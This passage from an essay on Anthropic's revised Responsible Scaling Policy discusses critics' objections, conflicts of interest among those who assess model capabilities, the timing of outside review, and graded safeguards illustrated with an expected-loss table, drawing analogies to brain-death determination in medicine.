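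Anthropic's main reason for this condition is that a pause by one careful company might leave the least careful ones to set the pace. In terms of the loss ratio, one company's restraint prevents less harm if competitors would soon offer the same capability without safeguards. That may justify requiring less of one company, but it doesn't affect whether the company's model has the capability. A developer that finds a safeguard too expensive can say so and still report that it has not ruled the capability out.

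### What the critics say

The rewrite makes that kind of candor easier, because a bad finding no longer automatically leads to a pause. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), a commentary published by the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund consider Anthropic's choice the best of three options. Anthropic could have kept its promise to pause and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise on paper and used an existing escape clause, which would have rewarded it for arguing that its models added little risk. Instead, it dropped the promise and explained why.

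They still list serious drawbacks. A pause would have been a credible warning, and they doubt that a published report conceding an unacceptable risk would cause as much alarm. Other companies, many of which modeled their policies on Anthropic's, may weaken theirs without adding anything in return. Anthropic also sets its own goals and will mostly judge its own progress.

Mowshowitz is more critical in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), and asks who decides whether an argument is strong. If the developer decides, it can always convince itself when the stakes are high enough. Readers who trust Anthropic with this judgment may not want to trust every other AI company with it. Mowshowitz also objects that the new policy requires nothing before a release, so even an alarming report need not stop one.

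This objection and Karnofsky's point both concern assessors who have a stake in the result. Such assessors are tempted to misjudge the evidence under a strict rule, while a flexible rule lets them describe it accurately and then find reasons to proceed. The flexible rule is better for readers because they at least learn about the doubt, but it protects them only if someone acts on that doubt.

Changing the policy also raises a separate problem of trust. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote in the discussion of Karnofsky's essay that Anthropic employees had said on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. He considers the change a broken promise, though he also believes the security commitments were never achievable. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that the old text clearly stated when the company would pause, and that describing the text was different from promising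 never to revise it. Habryka compared this to a website that assures users it will never share their private messages, then changes its privacy policy a week later and shares them.

Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, so Hubinger is correct about the text. But a conservative rule is useful mainly because it restrains a developer when holding back would hurt the developer. If the developer can rewrite the rule at that point, outsiders should expect less from it than the wording suggests. Karnofsky answers that revision was difficult and took about a year, and that a bad commitment can force a company to do things that don't improve safety. Both points are fair, and together they favor promising less and keeping the promise.

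### Separating the judge from the beneficiary

Anthropic reduced the pressure on its assessors by removing the most burdensome consequences of their findings. A finding of brain death still has its full consequences, but the American guideline keeps organ recovery staff out of the evaluation.

Separating the examiner from the transplant surgeon has limits. The two may work for the same hospital, and Braksick and colleagues' survey suggests that an independent examiner can still be careless. Separation makes honest judgment more likely, but examiners also need skill, which comes from training and clear procedures.

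At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. In the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a commenter on the company's 2024 policy objected that a chief executive is "hugely incentivized" to release models, because holding one back might endanger the company. Another replied that the executives would only approve or reject a report arguing that the model was below the threshold. Requiring a written argument that others can criticize offers some protection. But the decisive step is still approving the report, and the person who approves it has the same incentive.

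Outside review is the obvious remedy, and Anthropic's current rules address some of the conflicts. Reviewers should have no financial interest in the company and should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income and reputation. This leaves few candidates. Karnofsky points out that many employees have friends in the small field of AI safety and could become major donors to the nonprofits best able to do the reviews. He adds that government agencies are unlikely to want to comment publicly on individual companies.

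The timing of the review is a bigger weakness. A reviewer receives the report within a week of the board receiving it and has 30 days to comment, but by then the two executives have already approved it. In a hospital, surgeons must wait for the neurologist's opinion before removing organs. Anthropic says it may eventually require reviewers to finish before the board considers a report, but even then the review would come after the executives' decision.

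The company itself says it would probably be best in the long term for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. Mowshowitz sees a danger in this too, since a government that can veto releases could use that power to pressure a company for unrelated reasons.

A narrower separation would avoid part of this problem. An independent organization could decide only whether the evidence rules out a capability, and leave the choice of safeguards to the developer or the law. This is closer to medical practice, where the examiner determines whether the patient is dead but does not decide who receives the organs. The organization would need deep access to the model, enough time to use that access, and a duty to report before the release. It would have less power to abuse than a regulator with a veto, but it would also be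 less able to stop a reckless developer.

### More than one line

Another way to relieve the pressure is to make each finding less momentous. With a single line, a developer must choose between no safeguards and the full set, so a doubtful case becomes a fight over a large cost. Suppose that a capability would do 1,000 units of harm if the developer took no precautions. Light safeguards cost 5 units and prevent 60% of the harm, while full safeguards cost 100 and prevent 95%. The expected losses, including the cost of the safeguards, would be:

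| Probability that the capability is present | No safeguards | Light safeguards | Full safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5 | 7 | 100 |
| 5% | 50 | 25 | 103 |
| 50% | 500 | 205 | 125 |

If the developer could choose only between full safeguards and none, it should do nothing until the probability reached about 10.5%. With the light option available, it should adopt that option at about 0.8% and move to full safeguards at about 27%. The developer then has a suitable response for most of the grey zone, and less is at stake in each of the assessors' choices than in a single choice between full safeguards and none.

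Developers already vary safeguards by user. OpenAI's *Life science research special access program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers, and offers selected institutions a less restricted service after checking their security and the intended use. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives verified professionals more permissive safeguards. Vetting lowers the chance that a given user is dangerous, so it makes sense to block fewer of that user's requests. This approach mainly disadvantages people who cannot easily qualify. OpenAI's program is only for institutions with service agreements, which excludes independent researchers and many small laboratories.

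Grading safeguards by the strength of the evidence is less developed. Anthropic's policy mentions earlier thresholds for AI research that would trigger less demanding safeguards, but the company has not set any. They would have been useful in November, when METR's estimate put Anthropic close to a threshold that it was reluctant to say it had crossed.

Chris Painter of METR has warned that moving away from fixed thresholds could let danger rise gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. Graded safeguards have the same weakness if a developer can decide each small step as it goes. They would be safer if the developer published in advance the probability or test result that triggers each step, and if someone else judged whether the model had reached it.
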